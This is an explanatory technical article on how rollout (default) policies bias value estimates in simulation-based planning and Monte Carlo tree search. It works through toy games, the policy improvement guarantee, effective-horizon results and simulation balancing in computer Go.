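# How the default rollout policy biases value estimates in simulation-based planning

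## What does it mean to judge a state by a default policy?

Simulation-based planning is a family of artificial intelligence methods in which an agent plays out possible futures before choosing an action. To do this, it needs some way to predict what follows from an action, such as the rules of a game. The agent can seldom try every possible future. In the board game Go, a player has about 200 moves to choose from and a game lasts about 250 moves. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of possible positions at 10^170. So the agent compares a few options explicitly and picks every later action with a fixed rule that is usually fast to compute. This rule is the default policy, also called the rollout, playout, simulation or base policy. One continuation simulated with it is a rollout, a word from backgammon, where players "roll out" a position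 by playing it to the end many times with fresh dice. The agent judges each option by its average result over many rollouts.

That average estimates how well the default policy would do from the state onward. The agent usually needs an estimate of how well it could do or will do itself, and either can be very different from how well the default policy would do.

### States, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, then receives a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In a board game, the state is the position, an action is a move, and the reward is typically zero until the end, when its value depends on whether the game is a win, a draw or a loss. A policy π gives the probability of each available action in every state.

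Two value functions follow, here in the form that Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, use for board games:

V^π(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, take every action from π ]

Q^π(s,a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, take a first, then every action from π ]

E stands for the average over chance, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In board games γ is normally 1, so we can omit it from here on. V^π(s) is the expected total reward from s if π chooses every action. Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from s if the first action is a and π chooses the rest.

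The superscript in V^π(s) is necessary because a state has a value only under a particular policy. This holds even for the optimal value, V*(s), which is the largest V^π(s) that any policy π can reach. It is the value of s for an agent that makes no mistakes afterwards. Q*(s,a) is the optimal value when the first action is fixed as a.

For most problems of interest nobody can compute V^π or Q^π exactly, but anyone with a simulator can sample them. The agent takes action a in the simulator, lets the default policy play to the end, and notes the total reward G. After N rollouts the Monte Carlo estimate is the mean:

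Q̂(s,a) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

The simplest planner does this for each available action and takes the one with the highest mean. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) did this in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, whose backgammon experiments date from the 1990s. An existing policy made every decision inside the simulation, and the program then played the move with the best measured result. Their stated aim was to improve on the existing policy, which is more modest than finding the best move. The default policy can even be random. Plaat recounts that in 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program for small-board Go that averaged the results of random play. It had no knowledge of what a good position looks like and did not play great Go, but it played better than random.

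### Where the default policy enters tree search

Giving every first move the same number of rollouts wastes most of them on bad moves. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006, builds a tree of positions and concentrates rollouts on those with promising results so far. A typical search runs 1,000 to 10,000 iterations, each with four phases.

Selection starts at the current position and walks down through positions already in the tree. At each one a rule chooses the next move from stored statistics. The best-known rule, UCT, takes the move j with the largest value of

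w_j / n_j + C √(ln n / n_j)

where w_j is the number of wins in the n_j visits to that move, n is the number of visits to the position above it, and the constant C sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. When the walk reaches the edge of the tree, expansion adds a new position. Simulation then plays from this new position to the end of the game, and here the default policy picks every move, for both players. Backup carries the result back up the path and updates the counts of wins and visits along it.

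So the default policy acts in only one of the four phases. Its influence is wider than that, because the first thing the search learns about any new position is the outcome of a rollout, and the win rates that steer selection are averages of such outcomes. (In AlphaZero and many later systems a neural network's estimate of the position takes the place of the rollout.)

Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, goes further and argues that the rule inside the tree and the default policy outside it are one policy. This policy uses the search's statistics where they exist and elsewhere keeps its starting value, which is the default policy. Soemers and colleagues define nearly the same policy, using the share of visits to each move as the policy inside the tree, and treat the averages stored in the tree as estimates of what this mixture would achieve. On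 either reading, a value from MCTS is again the value of a particular policy, which uses search statistics near the root and the default policy further out.

### A game with three cards

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) includes a game small enough to work out by hand, though the paper uses it for the related question of what a predictive model does when conditioned on winning. In each of three rounds, the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Choosing three diamonds gives a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. All other sequences give 0.

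Take a default policy that picks each card at random with equal chances. After a first heart the later cards make no difference, so the rollouts average 1/2. After a first diamond, a rollout pays only if both remaining cards happen to be diamonds:

Q^π(start, diamond) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4

Q^π(start, heart) = 1/2

A planner that compares these numbers opens with a heart. But a player who opens with a diamond can play two more and collect 1 for certain, so Q*(start, diamond) = 1, while Q*(start, heart) stays at 1/2. The rollouts therefore rank the worse card first by a clear margin.

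*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a second toy example with the same structure and larger stakes. In this one-player game, going left ends the game with a reward of 1, and going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. Under a uniformly random default policy, the right branch is worth (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so left looks better, even though a player who goes right can choose the reward of 2. The paper's algorithm runs 501 simulations on the right branch, re-optimises the choice at the second step, and estimates the branch's value at about 1.98. Averaging the same number of simulations under the random policy would have given an estimate near −0.5.

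### Three sources of error

Write T(s,a) for the value that the estimate should stand for, whatever that is, and Q^π_sim for the default policy's value inside the simulator. The error of an estimate then splits exactly into three parts:

Q̂ − T = (Q̂ − Q^π_sim) + (Q^π_sim − Q^π) + (Q^π − T)

The term Q̂ − Q^π_sim is the sampling noise from running only N rollouts. It is zero on average. Its typical size is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single rollout's reward, so running four times as many rollouts halves the typical size.

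Simulator error is the difference Q^π_sim − Q^π, which is zero when the simulator is exact, as when it implements the rules of a board game. For inexact simulators, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds this error for any fixed policy by ε·H(H−1)/2. Here H is the number of steps, ε is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next-state probabilities, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.

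The remaining term, Q^π − T, is the policy gap. It persists even with a perfect simulation and a very large sample, because the rollouts then accurately estimate the value of the wrong policy.

More rollouts reduce the noise in a value estimate but not the bias from the default policy. In the three-cards game, suppose the planner runs the same number of random rollouts for each first card and tosses a coin when the averages tie. It correctly opens with the diamond 37.5% of the time with one rollout per card, about 24% of the time with four, and less than 0.1% of the time with a hundred. The planner chose correctly only because its estimates were noisy, so reducing the noise makes it choose the wrong card more often.

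*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) divides the error differently. It studies agents that search a few steps ahead in an approximate model and then rely on a learned value function. Its main bound has separate terms for error in the model, error in the value function and failure to optimise fully within the search. The value function's error is measured against V*, so if the function were trained to predict what a default policy achieves, the value term would include both the policy gap and ordinary fitting error. Separating the two is useful because more data can correct a bad fit to V^π, but not the fact that V^π is the wrong target.

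### Too low or too high, compared with what?

Bias is measured against a reference point, T, which we have not yet specified. There are two natural choices for T, and the same estimate can be too high under one and too low under the other.

One comparison is with the optimal value Q*, the most that any policy can achieve after the first action. Q^π can never exceed Q*, so if rollouts are wrong on average, they are too low. This argument requires a single agent, an exact simulator and no hidden information. It fails when there is an opponent, because the default policy plays the opponent's moves too. If a threat wins unless the opponent finds the one correct reply out of ten, a random opponent misses it nine times in ten, and rollouts give the threat a high value. Hidden information can also break the argument, for instance when the simulated player sees a card that the real player will not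 see, and an inexact simulator may contain rewards that do not exist. Even when these conditions hold, a single batch of rollouts can come out too high by luck, and a planner that reports the highest of several noisy averages will tend to report one that luck has inflated.

The other reference point is what the agent will actually achieve by following its future policy, μ. In that case T is Q^μ, and the policy gap can have either sign. Rollout estimates are too low if the default policy plays worse than the agent will, and too high if it plays better.

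Suppose a player of the three-cards game tries to play diamonds but succeeds in each later round with a probability of only 0.6. A first diamond is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to this player.

| First card | Random rollouts | Rollouts that always play diamonds | Optimal value | What the 0.6 player will get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Heart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

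The expert rollouts in the third column match the optimal value exactly, but for this player they overstate the diamond's value by 0.64 and rank it above the heart, even though it loses more often. The random rollouts understate the diamond's value by 0.11 and correctly rank the heart first. The diamond becomes the better card once the player's probability of choosing a diamond in each round exceeds √(1/2), about 0.71.

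Which of the two reference points is right depends on what the values are for. Soemers and colleagues deliberately judge each move of a simple policy by how well a much stronger MCTS player would do afterwards. They wanted to extract readable strategies from the policy, and a policy judged by its own later play would learn to avoid good positions that it cannot handle. The same scores would overestimate how well the simple policy does when it plays alone.

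An agent also doesn't always act the way it simulates. Take again the planner with random rollouts, and suppose something makes it open with a diamond. When it plans its next move, a second diamond averages 1/2 in its rollouts and a second heart averages 0, so with enough rollouts it plays the diamond. In the last round its options are worth 1 and 0, so it picks the better one and collects the full reward. Its estimate of 1/4 was therefore too low both for the best possible play and for the planner's own play. It was accurate only for a player who continues at random.

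### Why only differences count

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate uses nothing but the differences between estimates. If every option looks worse than it is by the same amount, the choice stays the same. Suppose option a is truly better than option b by an amount d, and write e(a) and e(b) for the errors of the two estimates. The agent prefers b exactly when

e(b) − e(a) > d

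The size of a bias does not by itself determine whether it causes a ranking error. In the three-cards game, with the noise averaged out, random rollouts estimate the diamond at 3/4 below its optimal value and the heart at exactly its optimal value. This difference of 3/4 exceeds the diamond's true lead of 1/2, so the rollouts wrongly rank the heart first. If a first heart instead yields the reward with probability 1/5, the diamond's error is still −3/4, but its true lead grows to 4/5, and random rollouts correctly rank it first, by 1/4 to 1/5.

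Value estimates go wrong in both toy games because the options depend so unequally on later play. Nothing the player does after a first heart can change its value, and Frankston and Howard's left branch ends the game immediately, so a poor default policy lowers only the estimate for the other option in each game, whose value still depends on good decisions.

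## When does a biased estimate still pick the right action?

In the three-cards game, a planner with random rollouts opens with a heart, the worse card. It still earns 1/2, while the policy it simulates, which chooses every card at random, earns 3/8 on average. For any policy π in any Markov decision process, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q^π does at least as well as π.

### The improvement guarantee

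The proof takes a few lines. Let π′ be the policy that takes an action with the highest Q^π in every state. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π might take in s, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Therefore

V^π(s) ≤ max_a Q^π(s,a) = E[ R₁ + V^π(S₁) ]

where R₁ and S₁ are the reward and the state that follow the action of π′. The same inequality holds in S₁, so putting E[ R₂ + V^π(S₂) ] in place of V^π(S₁) can only raise the right-hand side. Repeating this step until the episode ends gives

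V^π(s) ≤ max_a Q^π(s,a) ≤ E[ R₁ + R₂ + V^π(S₂) ] ≤ … ≤ V^π′(s)

The chain also shows that the highest Q^π value is a lower bound on expected return, provided the agent keeps choosing this way at every step.

Policy iteration, a classic method for solving decision problems, repeats the procedure with π′ as the next default policy. In the three-cards game, the second round is enough to find the right first card. After a first diamond, π′ plays two more diamonds, so rollouts under π′ give the diamond a value of 1 and the heart a value of 1/2.

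The guarantee requires exact values. If every estimate can be off by up to ε, the action that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to 2ε, and the chain of inequalities allows that loss at every step. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, treat this as decision-making under uncertainty. Their rule stays close to the current policy and multiplies each action's estimated advantage over that policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the assumed prior variance of the true advantages. An action with a noisier estimate therefore needs a larger estimated advantage to be chosen. The rule improved aggregate performance in several systems, including a version of AlphaZero for chess and 9×9 Go. But its derivation assumes that errors around Q^π average to zero, so it addresses noise and does not reduce the policy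 gap.

Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon experiments show how large the improvement can be. They tested several default policies on about 800 positions and measured each player's average loss per move, in points per game. The reference values came from rollouts by TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network program.

| Default policy | Loss per move when it plays directly | Loss per move when choosing by its rollouts | Ratio |
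|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |

Rollouts cut the loss for every policy, including the random one. In full games, the simple network without rollouts lost to TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game. When it chose moves by its own rollouts, the margin shrank to 0.01. But the guarantee is only relative to a player's own default policy. The planner with random rollouts still lost about three times as much per move as the simple network did without rollouts.

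These experiments came close to meeting the assumptions of the proof. The rules and the odds of the dice are known, so the simulator was exact. Collecting enough samples was harder. Candidate moves often differ by about 0.01 points, and Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling them apart takes 10,000 or more rollouts per move. With about 20 legal moves, one decision would take hundreds of thousands of rollouts, which they reduced to tens of thousands by dropping hopeless candidates early. The proof also assumes that the opponent is a fixed part of the environment. Since the default policy played both sides in the rollouts, the guarantee applies only to games against an opponent who moves as the default policy does. TD-Gammon moved differently, so the proof does not guarantee the gains against it.

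### Why only the ranking matters

Doing better than a random player is a low bar. The planner picks the best action available only if the default policy's values and the optimal values have the same action on top:

argmax_a Q^π(s,a) = argmax_a Q*(s,a)

James, Konidaris and Rosman (2017), in *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, argue that this is the property to look for in a default policy, rather than good play or accurate values. (A policy that plays better can also rank worse.)

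Their simplest example is a walk along a chain of states numbered 0 to N. The agent steps left or right, every step costs 1, and the episode ends at state N. A step to the left from state 0 leaves the agent where it is. The best policy always goes right, so the optimal value is minus the number of steps remaining:

V*(s) = s − N

For a policy that goes left or right with equal probability, the value is

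V^π(s) = (N + s + 1)(s − N)

With N = 10, an agent in state 0 needs 10 steps to reach the goal, but random rollouts estimate 110. One step from the goal, they estimate 20. These are terrible estimates of V*, but James and colleagues say that they still rank the states correctly because V^π is a positive affine transformation of V*, which means V* multiplied by a positive constant plus another constant. Their conclusion is correct, but their reason is wrong because the multiplier, N + s + 1, changes with s. Multiplying out gives V^π = s² + s − N(N + 1), which increases with s over the whole chain. The state closer to the goal therefore always has the higher value, and a planner that compares the two neighbours moves toward the goal.

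The chain also shows that a correct ranking can be hard to detect from rollouts. Under the random policy, going right beats going left by 4s + 2, which is only 2 at the far end of the chain (s = 0). With N = 100, a random walk from there takes about 10,000 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 8,000. A planner would need over 30 million rollouts per action to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 2.

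### Smoothness

James and colleagues propose smoothness as the reason why random rollouts often rank actions correctly. A value function is smooth in their sense if nearby states have similar values: |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ M·d(s,t), where d is the distance between two states and M is a constant. Suppose rewards come only at the end, action a is better than action b by ε, and the agent can end up in n different final states. Random play might end in the best of them or in any of the others, but none of the others can be worse than the best by more than M·d_max, where d_max is the largest distance between any two states. The random policy's value for a is then at least

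Q*(s,a) − ((n − 1)/n)·M·d_max

and its value for b is at most Q*(s,b). So the random policy ranks a first whenever

M < nε / (d_max·(n − 1))

This condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because the same smoothness assumption also limits ε. If no two states differ in value by more than M·d_max, no two actions can either. With 1,000 final states, ε would have to be within 0.1% of that limit, which is true of few problems. The evidence for smoothness is also mostly experimental.

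In their main experiment, James and colleagues generated 10×10 grids in which moves had random effects, with a limit on how much these effects could differ between neighbouring cells. On each grid they computed the random policy's values with a discount factor of 0.95 and counted the cells where the best action according to those values was truly optimal. The share of such cells, averaged over 100 runs, fell as they loosened the limit. This supports the general idea, although the experiment varied the smoothness of the transitions and the inequality is about the smoothness of the values.

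Another of their experiments tested a full tree search on an unsmooth problem. The search looks for the highest point of a curve by repeatedly choosing the left or right half of an interval, and the default policy chooses halves at random. The left half of the curve oscillates very fast and peaks at 1. The right half is mostly smooth and peaks at 0.85. Random rollouts on the left average about 0.82 because they land on both peaks and troughs, so the left half looks worse than the right, where the search can easily find the peak. The search favored the right half at first and moved left only after many simulations, too late to locate a peak there. Its average score was 0.67.

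### How often random play ranks actions correctly

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured this in 155 deterministic environments taken from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen video games and 33 small gridworlds. They listed every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, so that they could compute the random policy's values and the optimal values exactly. To keep this feasible, they shortened some of the games. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps, with 3 to 18 actions to choose from.

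Acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. A single ranking error that lowers the return is enough to fail this test, so the greedy policy may still be nearly optimal in some of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO (proximal policy optimization) on every environment for five million steps. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts a neural-network policy towards actions that turned out better than expected. It found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where the random policy's ranking works (77%), and in 15 of the other 51 (29%). PPO does not plan with random rollouts, so the connection is indirect. A plausible reason is that PPO starts out acting almost at random, so its first updates favour actions that do well when random actions follow.

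PPO failed in 24 environments despite a correct ranking of actions. As on the long chain, a ranking can be correct even when the differences in value between actions are too small to detect. Laidlaw and colleagues built a measure of difficulty that accounts for both whether the ranking is correct and how easily those differences can be detected.

### GORP and the effective horizon

The measure comes from a deliberately simple algorithm called GORP, for Greedy Over Random Policy, which builds a plan one action at a time. To choose the next action, it lists every sequence of k actions and runs m episodes for each. Each episode replays the actions chosen so far, carries out the sequence, and then takes random actions until the end. GORP keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return.

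With A actions and episodes of T steps, GORP uses T²·A^k·m steps in total. A larger k means more explicit lookahead before random play takes over, and a larger m means less noise. Let m_k be the smallest m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The effective horizon is

H = min over k of ( k + log_A m_k )

so that the total cost with the best choice of k and m is T²·A^H. In the worst case, when nothing is known about a deterministic environment, the cost of learning grows like A^T. The effective horizon therefore replaces the full length of the task with a number that is often much smaller.

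In the three-cards game, lookahead must cover all three cards (k = 3) before the diamond gets a higher estimate than the heart. With k = 2, the last card is still random after two forced diamonds, so the average is 1/2 and the diamond only ties with the heart.

Other problems need little lookahead but a huge number of rollouts. Suppose there are 3 actions and 20 steps, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. With enough random rollouts, the correct first action ranks highest, because every other first action is worth exactly zero. But after the correct first action, random play finds the rest of the sequence only about once in 1.2 billion attempts, so the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a point, a few rollouts are enough, and the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the task. The same is true if all the points arrive at the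 end, because the rollouts run to the end.

Real benchmarks vary between these extremes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that H is at most 10.2. PPO solved this environment in fewer than 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps. Across all the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. The correlation was 0.69 for the best earlier theoretical bound and 0.77 for the learning time of DQN, another standard deep learning algorithm.

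Full-length games have too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues could compare only the algorithms' scores, using deterministic versions of seven Atari games. GORP beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three others.

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, so it fails when the same action can lead to different states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces it with SQIRL. SQIRL collects episodes of random play, trains a neural network to predict the random policy's Q-values, and then improves those predictions over k − 1 rounds, each time looking one step further ahead and taking the best action there. Because the network generalises between similar states, SQIRL does not need to revisit the same state repeatedly.

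The test used 155 environments, made unpredictable by a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned a return at least 95% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. Many of the rest needed only two to five steps of lookahead. SQIRL, which follows random play with a little lookahead, succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved and in none where both failed. It also failed in some environments where one of the other two succeeded, so this method does not account for everything that deep reinforcement learning can do.

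### Newer tests, and longer tasks

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, studied incoherence in 140 randomly generated environments with 4 to 122 states. Incoherence is roughly the extent to which a policy's choices fail to take its own later choices into account. It tended to be higher where acting greedily on the random policy's values led to more wrong actions, but the correlation was only 0.395. Its correlation with an estimate of the effective horizon was 0.244. The three quantities seem to be related, but none is a good substitute for another.

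An accurate value estimate for a suboptimal policy can be more useful than an unreliable estimate for the optimal one. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) use data collected by a fixed behaviour policy. An earlier method tries to learn the best policy for every possible reward at once, so its predictions and its policy keep changing together. Zheng and colleagues instead predict where the behaviour policy leads, then improve on it with a single greedy step. This does not generally give the optimal policy, but it improved performance on new rewards, without further training, by 24% on average across ten control tasks. In small test problems, it also made the errors in the learned predictions about 100,000 times smaller.

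*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one class of problems, acting greedily on the values of uniformly random play is always optimal. In these problems, each action leads to one definite new state, no two paths meet, and the only reward is a fixed amount for a correct final answer. A language model writing out a solution to a maths problem token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) fits this description. An action has a value above zero exactly when some continuation reaches a correct answer, so the greedy choice never enters a dead end while a way to succeed remains. The theorem does not cover the three-cards game because the heart offers a chance of a reward without requiring good play later. No such safe alternative exists when all successes are worth the same and none depends on luck.

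The theorem assumes exact values, but for a language model these are far too small to measure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, uniformly random writing produces a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts on average. The practical algorithm of He and colleagues therefore samples solutions from the pretrained model, which already writes plausible mathematics. On three sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 22.6% at the first attempt, compared with 14.4% for the best alternative method. This is a good result for the algorithm but weak evidence about uniformly random rollouts, because the algorithm doesn't use them.

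Starting from a capable model delays the problem of rare successes but doesn't remove it. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks with n parts, where the model solves each part with probability p and earns a reward only if it solves them all. The signal-to-noise ratio of each training update is then proportional to p^(n/2), which for p = 0.9 is 0.59 with 10 parts and 0.005 with 100. In one of their simulations, it took more than 12 million attempts to get one success.

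*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language-model agents. PPO was the best of three training methods on tasks that need at least 5 steps, but it had become ineffective at 15 steps because its value network had too few successes to learn from. At that length, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a value network, reached 40.6%, and the paper's own method reached 53.1%. One remedy is to lengthen the tasks gradually. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of multi-step tasks, this needs exponentially fewer samples than training on the longest tasks from the start. Each stage raises the policy's success rate, so it succeeds often enough to learn from the next stage.

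The points above concern how visible the ranking is on long tasks, but none of these studies measures whether the ranking is correct for long, open-ended work such as running a company or a research programme. The figure of 104 out of 155 describes short benchmark problems with a fixed score, a short list of actions and unlimited restarts from the same position. GORP depends on all of these features. Open-ended work usually has no restarts and no agreed final score, and it offers many safe options with modest rewards, like the heart, beside others that are valuable only if years of later decisions go well. Measuring how often a default policy ranks such options correctly would require their optimal values, which Laidlaw and colleagues could compute only because their program had listed every state.

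## Why can a stronger default policy lead to worse choices?

The improvement guarantee does not imply that a better default policy makes a better planner. Stronger default policies did produce stronger planners in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon experiments, but computer Go is a prominent counterexample.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) worked with MoGo, then the strongest program on the small 9×9 board. Its default policy followed a short list of handwritten rules. If the opponent's last move threatened to capture some stones, the policy saved them. If not, it played next to that move when the stones there matched a simple pattern. If no pattern matched, it captured stones if it could, and otherwise it played at random.

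Gelly and Silver tried to replace MoGo's rules with a policy based on a value function learned from self-play. They added an adjustable amount of randomness, since rollouts need some variety. With little or no randomness, the learned policy won more than 90% of its games against MoGo's rules. They then tested the full tree search with each default policy against the program GnuGo, using 5,000 simulations per move. For the learned policy, they chose the amount of randomness that gave the most accurate rollouts.

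| Default policy in the search | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|
| Random | 8.9% |
| Learned | 9.4% |
| MoGo's handwritten rules | 48.6% |

The standard error for the learned policy is 1.9 percentage points, so this test does not show that it was better than random. Gelly and Silver also had each policy play 1,000 rollouts from each of 200 positions with hand-labelled results. At every level of randomness, the learned policy's averages were further from the labels than those of MoGo's rules. The learned policies were still the stronger players in games started from those positions, so an unlucky choice of positions does not explain the result.

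The learned value function did help when Gelly and Silver used it to set the starting values of new positions in the tree. An improved version of the search then won 69% of its games against a stronger setting of GnuGo, up from 60%. Rollout results gradually outweigh a bad starting value, whereas a default policy affects every rollout.

### Strength and balance

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explained the paradox by separating two properties of a default policy. Let V*(s) now stand for the result of a two-player game from position s if both sides play perfectly, counted from Black's point of view. The error of the move at step t is the change it makes to this value:

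δ_t = V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

A perfect move has δ = 0. Black's mistakes make δ negative and White's make it positive. Silver and Tesauro measure strength by the expected squared error, so a strong policy has a low J:

J = E[ δ_t² ]

They measure imbalance over k moves by the square of the expected error, averaged over the positions s that the search evaluates:

B_k = E_s[ ( E[ δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_{t+k−1} | s_t = s ] )² ]

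B_k averages errors before squaring them, so mistakes by Black and White can cancel, whereas J squares first, so every mistake by either player counts against the policy.

Full imbalance, B_∞, adds up the errors until the end of the game. All the intermediate values then drop out of the sum:

δ_t + δ_{t+1} + … + δ_{T−1} = V*(s_T) − V*(s_t) = z − V*(s_t)

Here z is the final result, which equals V*(s_T) because no moves remain. Therefore

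B_∞ = E_s[ ( E[ z | s ] − V*(s) )² ]

The inner average E[z | s] is the value that the average outcome of rollouts from s would approach as their number grows without limit. Full imbalance therefore equals the mean squared bias of the rollout estimate, or the average squared policy gap when the reference point is perfect play. It is zero for a perfect policy. An imperfect policy can have very little full imbalance if its mistakes cancel, but even a fairly strong policy can have a lot if they do not.

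Silver and Tesauro illustrate this with an artificial game of 100 moves that is worth 0 under perfect play. Each player's errors follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average error is 1/λ. In one version, the players are strong but unequal (λ = 10 and λ = 5). In the other, both are weak (λ = 2).

If the players alternate, each makes 50 moves. The strong players lose 50 × 0.1 = 5 and 50 × 0.2 = 10 points, so the average rollout ends 5 points in favour of the first player. The weak players lose 25 points each, so their average is 0. By the measure J, the weak players are ten times worse (0.5 against 0.05). Their individual rollouts also vary more, with a standard deviation of 5 points against 1.6. But after 30 rollouts, the number in Silver and Tesauro's illustration, the weak players' average is typically off by about 0.9 points and the strong players' by about 5.

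The 5-point bias need not lead to worse choices. It is the same for every position with 100 moves to go, so it cancels when a planner compares two of them. If the planner averages point scores, the strong, unequal players are the better choice because their scores are less noisy, so the planner needs only a tenth as many rollouts to detect a given difference. Suppose instead that each rollout records only who won, as is usual in Go programs. The first player then wins over 99% of the strong players' rollouts, both from an even position and from one where that player is a point behind, so telling the two positions apart takes several times as many rollouts as with the weak players.

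The more serious problem in real games is a bias that differs between positions. Normally one policy plays both sides, so neither side is stronger overall, but in some positions good moves are much harder to find for one side than for the other. If Black's stones survive only when Black finds one particular move, while White can play almost anything, a policy that often misses such moves will make Black's position look worse than it is.

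### Balancing a policy on small boards

Silver and Tesauro trained default policies for 5×5 and 6×6 Go to test whether balance matters in practice. Each policy chose moves with probabilities that depended on 107 adjustable weights for small patterns of stones. One method, apprenticeship learning, imitated an expert's moves. Another, reinforcement learning, adjusted the weights to win more games.

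The balancing method compares the average rollout result from a position with the result of a deep search by Fuego, a much stronger Go program. If Black wins too few rollouts, the method changes the weights so that Black wins more of them. It does not matter whether Black plays better or White plays worse. Silver and Tesauro also tried a simpler version that balances only each pair of consecutive moves.

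Every policy then competed in a tournament in two forms, once playing directly and once inside a simple search. The search ran 100 rollouts for each legal move and picked the move with the most wins. The ratings are in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Default policy | 5×5, direct | 5×5, in search | 6×6, direct | 6×6, in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
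| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
| Apprenticeship learning | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, stopped early | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Balancing, whole games | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Balancing, pairs of moves | 720 | 1357 | 444 | 1109 |
| Fuego's own rollout rules | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

On the 5×5 board, the policy that was stopped early had trained for 20,000 games. Continuing to 100,000 games raised its rating in direct play from 816 to 947 but lowered the rating of the search that used it from 1234 to 1159. At these ratings, the search with the weaker policy should win about 61% of games against the other. The error of the rollout estimates also began to rise after 20,000 games. Silver and Tesauro suggest that the policy had become too deterministic, with weights that suited winning but no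 longer produced a representative range of games.

By itself, the balanced policy played worse than either of these, with a rating of 719, but search using it reached 1367. That was about as good as GnuGo, which has a large store of handwritten Go knowledge and rated 1376. On 6×6, GnuGo was well ahead at 1534. Balancing pairs of moves was also no longer enough there, and it rated almost 200 points below whole-game balancing.

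Fuego's rules did worst. When played directly, they easily beat random play, but on 5×5 a search using them rated 342 points below one using random rollouts. The rules derive from MoGo's, and their designers had tuned them for larger boards, so knowledge that helps on one board size can hurt on another.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is not entirely fair, because that method learned only from the results of its own games, while balancing also had Fuego's evaluations. Apprenticeship learning also had Fuego's judgements, and balancing still beat it by 260 points on 5×5. Unequal information doesn't explain the decline between 20,000 and 100,000 games, because both versions came from the same training run.

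### Larger boards and another kind of game

Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, tested simulation balancing on the 9×9 board in Erica, a competitive program with a full tree search. They replaced Erica's default policy, which imitated strong human players, with one balanced on 5,000 positions from Erica's own games. Erica evaluated each position with 100,000 rollouts. Its win rate against Fuego rose from 69% to 78% with the balanced policy. With an imitation policy trained on the same 5,000 positions, it was 41%.

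The 78% is probably a little high because it is one of the best results among many training settings, but most runs with good settings ended above 73%. The gain against GnuGo was small, from 59% to 63%. Huang and colleagues also mention that an earlier attempt to apply balancing to 9×9 Go failed, possibly because of bugs. They didn't measure how well the two default policies play on their own, so their result supports balancing but doesn't test the strength paradox.

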